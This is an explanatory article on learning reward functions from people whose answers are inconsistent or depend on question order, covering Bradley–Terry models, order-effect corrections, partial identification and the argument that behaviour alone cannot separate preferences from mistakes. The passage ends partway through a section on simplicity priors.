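# Reward learning from people whose answers are inconsistent or depend on question order

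## What reward learning assumes about the person who answers

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person, here called the respondent, wants from their choices, judgements or behaviour. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where a programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Most people could not do that, but they could watch two attempts and say which went better. The system tries to recover a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for those the respondent considers better.

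One way to learn a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts with observed behaviour and infers what reward would make it the best thing to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. Ng and Russell posed the IRL problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and noted that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. This ambiguity exists even when the person never makes a mistake. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort it by cause. A reward function that gives every state the same number makes all behaviour equally good, so no observation can rule it out. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units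 and the starting point differ. Watching the person for longer removes neither of these ambiguities. The remaining ambiguity arises because the environment may never force a choice that would distinguish two reward functions, and observing the person in other environments does help with this.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead judge a model's outputs. Developers fit a reward function to these judgements, then train the model to score well on it. RLHF has become the predominant method for aligning large language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026). When training the model, developers usually penalize it for drifting too far from the starting model, because the fitted reward becomes unreliable for outputs unlike those that people compared.

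### From a comparison to a number

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors could prefer one clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers recorded each answer as the two clips and a weight for each. A preferred clip got all the weight, and tied clips got equal weight. Records for language models are much the same, with two replies to the same prompt in place of the clips.

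To get from records to rewards the learner needs a model of how rewards produce answers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its original form, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks one item over another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as the exponential of a reward r, we get

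P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The chance that a person chooses A over B is a logistic function of A's reward minus B's. That chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2.

Training adjusts the rewards so that the model's predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, as measured by cross-entropy. If 65 of 100 records for a pair of replies favour A, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding ten to the reward of every reply leaves them unchanged.

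The counterpart for behaviour is the Boltzmann model, also known as the noisily rational model. A person faces a set of options and picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), where the sum runs over all options c′

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that this one formula can describe many kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, and with β equal to 1 the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. In a demonstration, the case IRL deals with, the options are all the paths the person might have taken. Nobody lists those paths, so the learner has to guess the set, and a bad guess gives a bad inference. Jeon and colleagues even treat switching off a robot as a choice of this kind, with "do nothing" as the other option.

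*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that when the rationality parameter β is zero, the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option. Because β and r enter the model only as a product, a careful respondent with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences can produce identical percentages. The model also satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is on offer.

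Both formulas assume that each respondent has a hidden reward function that generates their answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They also give a weaker version, in which the hidden reward only has to be a reasonable modelling assumption.

### What coherence requires

Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers whichever of two clips has the higher total reward. This condition is demanding because reward totals rank clips consistently, and people's preferences may not.

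Reward learning gives each reply a number. Any two numbers can be compared, so the respondent must be able to rank any two replies or call them equal. This is completeness. Christiano and colleagues left out of the database every pair that a contractor could not compare. Numbers are also ordered, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, which is transitivity. The reward r(A) depends only on reply A and the prompt it answers, not on the time of day or the previous question. Coherence therefore requires the same answer under every frame. A frame is a feature of how someone puts a question, such as its place in a sequence, that changes answers but that the analyst has decided does not change which reply is better.

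People depart from this ideal in ways that call for different treatment. The mildest is random error, where the same person, asked the same question in the same circumstances, answers differently for no systematic reason. The Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann models allow for such errors and predict that they are most common when two rewards are close and vanish as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe that their contractors' errors would vanish, so they assumed a 10% chance that any answer was picked at random. Under that assumption, even a far worse clip is preferred 5% of the time.

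The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a respondent who usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose each of these choices comes up 70% of the time. To match that rate, the model needs a reward gap of about 0.85 in favour of each winner, but the three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) always sum to zero. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the model's best fit gives all three replies the same reward and predicts 50% throughout, even though the choices follow a regular pattern. Rawat makes the general point that Bradley–Terry forces stochastic transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C.

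Answers can also depend on which option the respondent sees first. Showing each reply first half the time partly corrects for this. If being shown first helps both replies by the same amount, the better reply still comes out ahead on average. Horter and colleagues take this precaution when they use a language model as a judge, showing it every pair in both orders.

The last failure is the question-order effect, in which asking one question first changes the answer to another. There is usually no opposite question that would cancel the effect of the earlier one. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, points out that people's preferences shift as they label many examples in a row, while the reward model treats the labels as independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that changes in the rater's state during the work systematically distort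 the labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls some kind of inconsistency routine for the typical annotator in two widely used datasets.

### Two replies and a question about candour

Suppose a company wants to know which of two replies its assistant should give to a user who has shared a business plan. Reply A lists the plan's weaknesses bluntly, while reply B is warmer and mentions them in passing. A large number of respondents choose between the replies and also say how much candour matters to them in an assistant. A coin toss decides which question comes first. Reply A is chosen by 65% of respondents when the candour question comes first and by 40% when the comparison does.

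Each respondent compares the replies once, and the company randomises which reply appears first on the screen. The groups are so large that chance cannot explain the difference between them. Which reply do people prefer?

A reward model that the company trains on the first group will put A ahead by 0.62, and one trained on the second group will put B ahead by about 0.41. Pooling the groups does not help much, because the winner then depends on the share of sessions that open with the candour question, which a survey designer might set for convenience without thinking about preferences. With equal groups, 52.5% of all answers favour A, so A wins narrowly. If only one session in five had opened with the candour question, the figure would be 45% and B would win. The break-even point is two sessions in five.

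It is also unclear which group to believe, because the percentages fit three explanations. The candour question may have reminded people of something they care about but tend to forget when they see a blunt reply, in which case 65% is nearer the truth. People may instead have felt they had to choose the blunt reply because they had just said that candour matters, in which case 40% is nearer. Or the question "which do people prefer?" may have no answer until someone says more about what it means.

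### Targets and identification

What a learned reward means depends on the target, the quantity the learner is meant to recover. The target could be one person's ranking of A and B, or the share of people who prefer A. These can easily differ. If 65% of answers favor A, everyone could be choosing A with probability 0.65, or 65% of people could always choose A while the rest never do. Bradley–Terry fits the same reward gap in both cases. Horter and colleagues use a third target, the preferences a person would express if cognitive bias did not interfere.

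Econometricians separate two problems in learning a target from data. Sampling error arises because we observe only some people, and it shrinks as we observe more. Identification concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. A target is point identified if unlimited data and the assumptions together leave exactly one possible value. It is partially identified if they leave a set of possible values, called the identified set. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes this set as all the values that could have generated the observed distribution, given the assumptions.

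Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses missing answers to show the difference, and the same reasoning applies to a choice between replies A and B. Suppose everyone prefers one or the other, 20% of the people in a survey skip the question, and 60% of those who answer choose A. Then 48% of the whole sample chose A. The share who prefer A could be as low as 48%, if everyone who skipped prefers B, or as high as 68%, if they all prefer A.

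| People asked | Answers | Share of answers for A, with 95% sampling error | Possible share of everyone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 60%, give or take 4.8 points | about 48% to 68% |
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 60%, give or take 0.5 points | 48% to 68% |

Asking a hundred times as many people cut the sampling error to a tenth but left the interval 20 points wide, because 20% of the answers were still missing. If we assume that people who skipped the question have the same preferences as those who answered, the interval shrinks to a single value, 60%. But that assumption cannot be checked against the data, and Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Molinari recommends first reporting what can be concluded from the data alone, then how much each added assumption shrinks the set of possible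 answers.

The candour survey has the same structure. With more respondents, the company could estimate the 65% and the 40% as precisely as it likes, but it still wouldn't know whether either number is the share of people who prefer A.

### Where researchers go from here

Some researchers keep one fixed reward function and model how noise and bias distort it in people's answers. Horter and colleagues, for example, lower β for answers that look biased. Others add normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, because, by an impossibility theorem, behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two. Manski's approach suggests keeping all the preferences or reward functions that the answers allow and taking the whole set into account when making decisions. Researchers can also give up the single reward function, either by using methods that permit cycles, several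 of which Rawat surveys, or by treating preferences as constructed during answering from whatever the question makes salient.

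## Treating inconsistent answers as a fixed reward plus noise and bias

A learner that only counts choices will infer that someone who smokes every day but wants to quit values smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this case to show that a learner can predict behaviour well and still misread what a person values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We don't infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline, because we know people tend to underestimate how long work takes. Knowing this lets us reason back from what the student did to what the student wanted.

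The case for keeping a single reward function is that people do want things, and their errors have a structure that a learner can model and undo. The model of the errors is part of what researchers call the planner, the function that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including every bias and error. Given the planner, a learner can search for the reward function that would have produced the observed answers.

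Errors can even help the learner infer a person's rewards. In an example from *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), a perfectly rational person choosing between A and a slightly worse B picks A every time, which reveals the ranking but not the size of the gap. Someone who sometimes confuses options of similar value will occasionally pick B, and how often this happens shows how close the two are. Systematic bias can help too. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards near it, so the learner finds out nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner which one is larger.

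### An order term in the Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians have long had a correction for order. In taste tests, people may prefer a sample simply because they tried it first, and in sport the home team usually has an advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* sets out the version that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977, which multiplies the strength of whichever item comes first by a constant γ. If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition. Writing δ for the logarithm of γ, the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B, are

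r(A) − r(B) + δ when A comes first, and r(A) − r(B) − δ when B comes first.

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends this to other circumstances that affect who wins, giving each its own term. These circumstances could include the order of questions in a survey.

In the candour survey, the log-odds of choosing the blunt reply A are ln(65/35) = 0.619 when the candour question comes first and ln(40/60) = −0.405 when the comparison does. Suppose that the two orders push people equally hard in opposite directions. Writing g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B), we have

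g + δ = 0.619
g − δ = −0.405

Half the sum gives g = 0.107, and half the difference gives δ = 0.512. A is slightly better than the other reply, since about 53% of people would choose it without the push. Unlike pooling, this method gives the same result whatever the mix of sessions, because the model fits each group separately.

Suppose instead that the answer to the first question is unbiased, because no earlier question has influenced it. The comparison-first group then gives the reward gap directly as −0.405, so B has the higher reward. Asking the candour question first adds 1.024 to the log-odds.

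Both versions reproduce the 65% and the 40% exactly, so surveying more people cannot show which is right. The survey gives two numbers, but the general model has three unknowns, which are the reward gap and a separate push for each order. If one order pushes towards A and the other towards B, the sizes of the two pushes must add up to 1.024. A has the higher reward if asking the comparison first accounts for more than about 40% of that total, and B does if it accounts for less.

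### Swapping replies and swapping questions

The symmetric assumption is easy to defend for two replies on a screen. If being on the left adds δ to a reply's score, A gains δ when it is on the left, and B gains the same δ when the company swaps them. The minus sign appears because a gain for B is a loss for A. The swap changes nothing else, because the respondent still reads the same two texts and answers the same question. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses a preference for items on the left as its standard example of an order effect.

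The order effect may not be the same size for every competitor. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, developed a model for tournament chess in which the order effect can be larger for stronger players, and applied it to US Chess Open games from 2006 to 2019. A more flexible option, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treats a team at home and the same team away as separate competitors. Each reply would then have one strength for the first position and another for the second, and someone would have to decide how to combine them into a reward.

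However, the size of an order effect can change without indicating a problem. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), language models that act as judges show the most position bias when the two replies are close in quality. A constant δ would produce this pattern. If δ is 0.5, swapping the replies moves the share choosing A by about 24 percentage points when their rewards are equal, but by only about 5 when the rewards differ by 3.

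Swapping two questions is a different operation. When the candour question comes first, respondents have just said how much they value candour, which may push them towards candour in the comparison. Putting the comparison first removes any such push but adds no push towards warmth. The company could ask a third group how much they value warmth before showing them the replies, but it would still have to assume that the warmth question pushes as hard as the candour question does.

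The alternative is to assume that a first answer is unbiased. This sounds more natural, but it is also a substantive assumption, because respondents react to whatever stands out in the replies even on the first question. The tone of a blunt reply, for example, may stand out more than its usefulness.

### Frames that add to an option's utility

*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) presents an economic model in which framing can change a product's utility. The frames are labels that shops and websites put on some products, such as "best-seller" or "recommended". An unlabelled product x has utility u(x), and a labelled one has u(x) + v(x), where the boost v(x) is never negative. Each consumer picks the product with the highest total utility, so changing the labels can change choices even when u and v stay fixed.

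This model is attractive because data can refute it. Cheung and Masatlioglu give an example in which 70% of people choose product a when no product has a label, 45% choose it when only b or only c has one, and 10% choose it when both do. Product a loses customers with each label on a rival, as in ordinary framing, but the model doesn't allow a loss this large. Under the model, anyone who abandons a when both rivals have labels would also abandon it when at least one of them has the only label. Labelling b alone lowers a's share by 25 points, and so does labelling c alone, so labelling both can lower it by at most 50 points, to 20%. A share of 10% is therefore inconsistent with the model, however much people vary in their tastes and their susceptibility to labels.

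Even if a population passes the test, its choices may not determine how common each type of chooser is. In a two-product example, Cheung and Masatlioglu show that any share from 20% to 30% for people who choose a unless b alone has a label fits the data equally well. To get unique values, they add a stronger assumption, a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for any number of options. Each product's chance of being chosen is proportional to its weight, which is u without a label and u + v with one. The learner can then estimate u from choices made when no product has a label, and v from choices made when one product at a time has a label.

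In the candour survey, we could treat the candour question as a label on reply A. The comparison-first group then has no label, so A has a weight of 0.40 and B has 0.60, which makes B the better reply. For A to reach 65% in the other group, its weight must rise to 1.114, a boost of 0.714. We could equally treat the candour-first group as neutral and suppose that asking the comparison first boosts B. The weights are then 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, which makes A the better reply, and B's boost is 0.625. Somebody has to choose which question order counts as having no frame, although the unframed condition is fairly obvious with a best-seller badge.

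### Inferring the bias together with the reward

An order term deals with one bias that the analyst has named in advance. Evans and colleagues, in an early attempt at something more ambitious, built a learner that considers several explanations at once. It watches an agent walk through a small grid of streets to a place to eat. The agent may have false beliefs about which places are open, may act partly at random, and may discount the future in a way that makes it change its mind. The learner uses Bayes' theorem:

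P(utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise | actions) ∝ P(actions | utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise) × P(utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise)

The left-hand side is the joint posterior, the probability of each combination of preferences and errors given what the agent did. To compute it, the learner works out how an agent with each combination would behave, then raises the probability of combinations that make the observed route likely and lowers the rest.

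The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a more impatient agent. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. On day 0, $100 due on day 30 is worth 3.23 and $110 due on day 31 is worth 3.44. The agent therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. Evans and colleagues call an agent naive if it does not foresee this reversal and sophisticated if it does. A sophisticated agent avoids temptation where it can.

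In one example, the learner observes an agent make three trips. The agent eats at a donut chain twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids passing a donut shop. The learner of Evans and colleagues assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, whereas a learner that counts choices would conclude that the agent prefers donuts. A preference for donuts would not explain the detour, but someone who prefers the café and knows that they give in to nearby donuts might well take it. A model without inconsistent discounting has to treat the café trip as noise.

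This may be the best argument for modelling bias explicitly. A Boltzmann model would treat the agent's inconsistency as unexplained error, whereas a model that includes bias can use it as evidence about which bias the agent has. But 0.59 is only slightly above even odds, and it rises when the prior gives less probability to very noisy agents. Evans and colleagues also showed the trips to 50 people, of whom 54% thought that the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, which includes an even split. These people did not know the agent's true preferences either, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

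The learner's conclusion also depends on which errors it considers. When people did not know whether the agent had accurate information, they rated explanations based on false beliefs above those based on temptation. One participant suggested that the agent was heading for a noodle shop, found it closed, and settled for the café. This explanation fits the same route but implies that the agent likes noodles best.

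### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to write down the possible biases by hand, while Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could pick them up from data. Behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the reward, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, although they admit that people probably have different biases for different tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the true rewards in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

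The learned planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the demonstrator will do. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the algorithm trains the network on those tasks until its predictions match the demonstrator's moves. It then keeps the network fixed and, for each new task, searches for rewards that make the network predict the demonstrator's moves. If no rewards are known, the algorithm first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together.

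The demonstrators were simulated agents on random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, two discounted future rewards hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Shah and colleagues also made a noisy version of each agent, which brought the total to twelve. To score the learner, they planned optimally with the rewards it inferred and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward this plan earned.

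| How the learner models the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

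Learning the planner beat both of the usual assumptions on average. The gain was largest for some of the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive one, learning the planner from known rewards earned 98.5%, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann assumption. Without the assumption of near-optimality, the learner recovered almost nothing (last row of the table).

Shah and colleagues still had reservations about the result. When the demonstrator was optimal, using an exact model of its planning yielded 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the learned planners yielded about 87%. They judged that the error from the network's rough approximation of planning outweighed the benefit of adapting to unknown biases. They tested the idea only in simulation, because with real people they would have had no true reward to compare the results with.

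*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of that drawback by dropping the planner and training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where both are known. On the grids of Shah and colleagues, this came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator. In another test, a simulated robot had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards, while standard imitation methods made no progress.

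Their method coped better with demonstrators that were consistently wrong than with very noisy ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, anyone who knows the rule can work out the goal, whereas random movement destroys information. This supports the idea that a bias is harmless once the learner knows it. But here the learner can only get that knowledge from tasks with known rewards, and by assuming that people will keep behaving as they did in those tasks. In a simulator, the programmer sets the rewards. For the candour survey, the company would need respondents whose real preference between blunt and warm replies it already knew.

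### More detailed models of error

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the variation in people's answers to their beliefs about the system they are training. Suppose a respondent compares a short drive along a cliff edge with a longer, safer route. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the short route, while someone who expects mistakes will not, even if both care equally about speed and safety. Dandekar and colleagues include this belief in the formula that predicts the answer. In their study with human participants, priming people about the system's abilities had a statistically significant effect on their preferences. An earlier question might similarly change what respondents expect of the system without changing their reward function.

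People may also answer differently over time because they are still learning what works. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model a person who starts out choosing badly and improves. In one version, the person's choices approach the Boltzmann model. In the other, the person is "no-regret", which roughly means that the person's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. The paper proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and proves that no guarantee is possible for others. A related proposal, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, is to study shifts within one rater as variation with its own structure, as earlier work did for stable differences between raters.

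Some biases are much harder to recover than others. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) took the reward as known and tried to estimate which objects a driver tends to ignore. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different mix of biases. A tendency to ignore traffic cones, which carried a 10-point penalty if hit, was easier to detect than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carried a 100-point penalty. The larger penalty gave drivers good reason to pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias seldom showed in their driving. If the learner had to infer the rewards as well, there would be more ways to explain the same driving.

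Horter and colleagues, who lower the rationality parameter β for answers that look biased, leave the diagnosis to a language model. It estimates the probability D that a bias influenced an answer, and the learner then sets

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))]

where θ is the level of suspicion at which an answer starts to lose much of its weight, and k determines how sharply it does so. The estimate concerns the answer a person chose, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps nearly full weight. To test this, Horter and colleagues took questions with known correct answers and generated training labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The models they trained this way picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β.

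Lowering β makes an answer count for less, but it never reverses which option the answer favours, as subtracting an order effect can. The result also depends heavily on which answers are judged unreliable. Suppose the two groups in the candour survey are equally large, and the company sets β to 0.2 for the candour-first answers and to 1 for the others. The best-fitting reward gap is about −0.27, and B wins. If the company distrusts the comparison-first answers instead, the gap is about 0.51, and A wins. Horter and colleagues could tune θ and k against correct answers, but a choice between a blunt reply and a warm one may not have a correct answer.

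### What a correct error model identifies

If the model of the errors is right, this approach can recover a single reward function. Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward weights as the number of random comparisons grows, provided every respondent follows the Boltzmann model with a positive, finite β that the learner knows. The zero point of the scale stays arbitrary, and so does the unit if β is unknown. Cheung and Masatlioglu likewise identify u and v only up to a common multiple.

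For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, a correct planner may leave more about the reward undetermined than this, because the ambiguity that Ng and Russell noted remains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 result that partly addresses the problem. If the learner has seen the person in environments that differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, it can apply its conclusions to new environments without fully identifying the reward.

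The two calculations for the candour survey conflict in a different way, because they rank the replies in opposite orders. Shifting or rescaling a reward function never changes which reply ranks higher, so it cannot turn a gap of 0.107 in favour of A into a gap of 0.405 in favour of B. Each result is correct under its own model of the order effect, and at most one of those models is right.

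## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Both models of the order effect in the candour survey relied on an analyst to decide which answers the order had distorted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observing more behaviour and favouring simple explanations cannot replace this judgement. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of a planner and a reward function, and show that behaviour alone puts no limit on what the reward function might be.

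### Planners, rewards and policies

A policy, written π, specifies what a person does in every situation. The description of a situation can include everything that happened earlier, so one policy can cover what a respondent answers with and without a previous question. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if

p(R) = π

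Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task easier by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy. It can predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add nothing. It only has to determine which compatible pair of planner and reward function is the right one.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. For example, someone who spends every evening helping the neighbours could have a reward function that values only stamp collecting and a planner that ignores it.

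Bayes' theorem offers no way around this. To judge how well R explains the behaviour, the learner has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p

Here P(p) is the probability of each planner p before the learner sees any behaviour, and the formula cannot be evaluated without it. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's principle that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

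### One respondent, five explanations

A respondent might choose the blunt reply A whenever the candour question comes first, and the warmer reply B whenever the comparison comes first. At least five planner–reward pairs produce exactly these answers.

| Explanation | Rewards of A and B, candour question first | Rewards of A and B, comparison first | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better, and the candour question biases the answer | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Adds 2 to A if the candour question came first, then picks the higher total |
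| A is better, and starting with the comparison biases the answer | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Adds 2 to B if the comparison came first, then picks the higher total |
| The better reply depends on the order | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Picks the higher reward |
| A is better, but the respondent aims for the worse reply | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 | Reverses the sign of both rewards, then does the same as the planner in the top row |
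| Neither reply is better | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Gives these two answers whatever the rewards are |

The two bias explanations imply opposite conclusions about which reply is better. If the better reply depends on the order, the respondent values the order itself or something that comes with it. For example, a respondent who has just said that candour matters may sincerely want a reply consistent with that statement.

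Nothing in the answers rules out a respondent who aims for the worse reply, however perverse that sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann write −p for the planner that reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. The two reversals cancel, so if (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it too. Under (−p, −R), the respondent prefers the blunt reply but tries to choose the warm one, and picks the blunt one only when the candour question throws them off.

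Knowing the respondent's inner workings would not by itself be enough to tell preferences from mistakes. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a blog post by Armstrong, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a button called X, and then switches to a different one. We know the agent's complete algorithm, but pressing X could still amount to coercing it, freeing it from coercion, or changing what it enjoys. Asking the candour question could likewise pressure the respondent, free them to admit what they want, or change what they want.

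### Three pairs that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that are compatible with any policy π, and call them degenerate. The simplest combines a reward of zero for everything with the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, so it describes a person who acts as observed without preferring any outcome.

Another uses the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever the person does in a situation and 0 to every alternative. This person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. If we negate both the planner and the reward function, we get someone who dislikes everything they do and always fails to avoid it.

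In the greedy pair for the survey respondent, which reply is better depends on the order. Many people would take this explanation seriously, so a degenerate pair is not always absurd. But the same construction can explain any bias as a preference.

### Why more environments do not help

Ordinary IRL has a different kind of ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in the standard models, the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their long-run values, and behaviour reveals only these differences. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the ambiguity this leaves in a fixed environment is that the learner can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving, adjusted for discounting, without changing the behaviour that the reward predicts.

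Observing the person in other environments reduces this ambiguity. Amin and Singh show that if the experimenter can design the environments freely, a small number of them is enough to identify the person's reward function except for its units and zero point. This does not hold if the person is indifferent to everything.

But Amin and Singh assume that the person acts optimally in every environment, so they know the planner. When the learner doesn't know the planner, observing the person in a new environment only reveals more of the policy. Someone who prefers warm replies and always picks the reply they like more behaves, in every environment, exactly like someone who prefers blunt replies and always picks the reply they like less. A learner that confuses the two gets the ranking of replies backwards, whereas a mistake about units leaves the ranking unchanged.

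Even an experiment designed to expose a bias cannot separate it from a preference without assumptions about the person. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, imagines a person who bids more for chocolate after hearing a high random number. The person may have an anchoring bias, or may enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. To test this, we could let them choose the number. Someone who enjoys the match should choose a low number and pay less, while someone who knows about their bias should choose the amount they think the chocolate is worth, so that the bias doesn't change their bid. But this test assumes that people want to keep their money and understand their biases. Without such assumptions, an extra term in the reward function can explain either result.

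### How much a wrong reward can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show how badly a learner might do. The theorem concerns agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward, such as a house robot that gets a maximal reading when the shower short-circuits its sensor. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy. If every reward function and every form of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

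The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for t steps. In the mirror world the true reward is 1 minus the original, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same thing. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, earning G in the original and t − G in the mirror. If M and m are the most and least that any policy could earn in the original, the most in the mirror is t − m. The two regrets are

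M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the world with the widest gap between M and m gives the theorem.

Suppose an assistant must send one of two replies, A or B. The better reply is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If the assistant sends A with probability q, its expected regret is 1 − q when A is better and q when B is better. Choosing by coin toss minimises the larger of these two regrets, making both 1/2, compared with 1 for always sending the wrong reply.

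Armstrong and Mindermann's version replaces the corruption with an unknown planner. In the published NeurIPS 2018 reviews of their paper, one reviewer saw little novelty in this step. Everitt and colleagues did not find their own theorem surprising, because allowing every form of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Such a result doesn't require a large range of possible rewards, though. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and a reward function for each, in which no policy can guarantee more than half the attainable value.

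### Why simplicity does not exclude the degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that assuming simple hypotheses are more probable does not solve this problem, although it usually does for theorems of this kind. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

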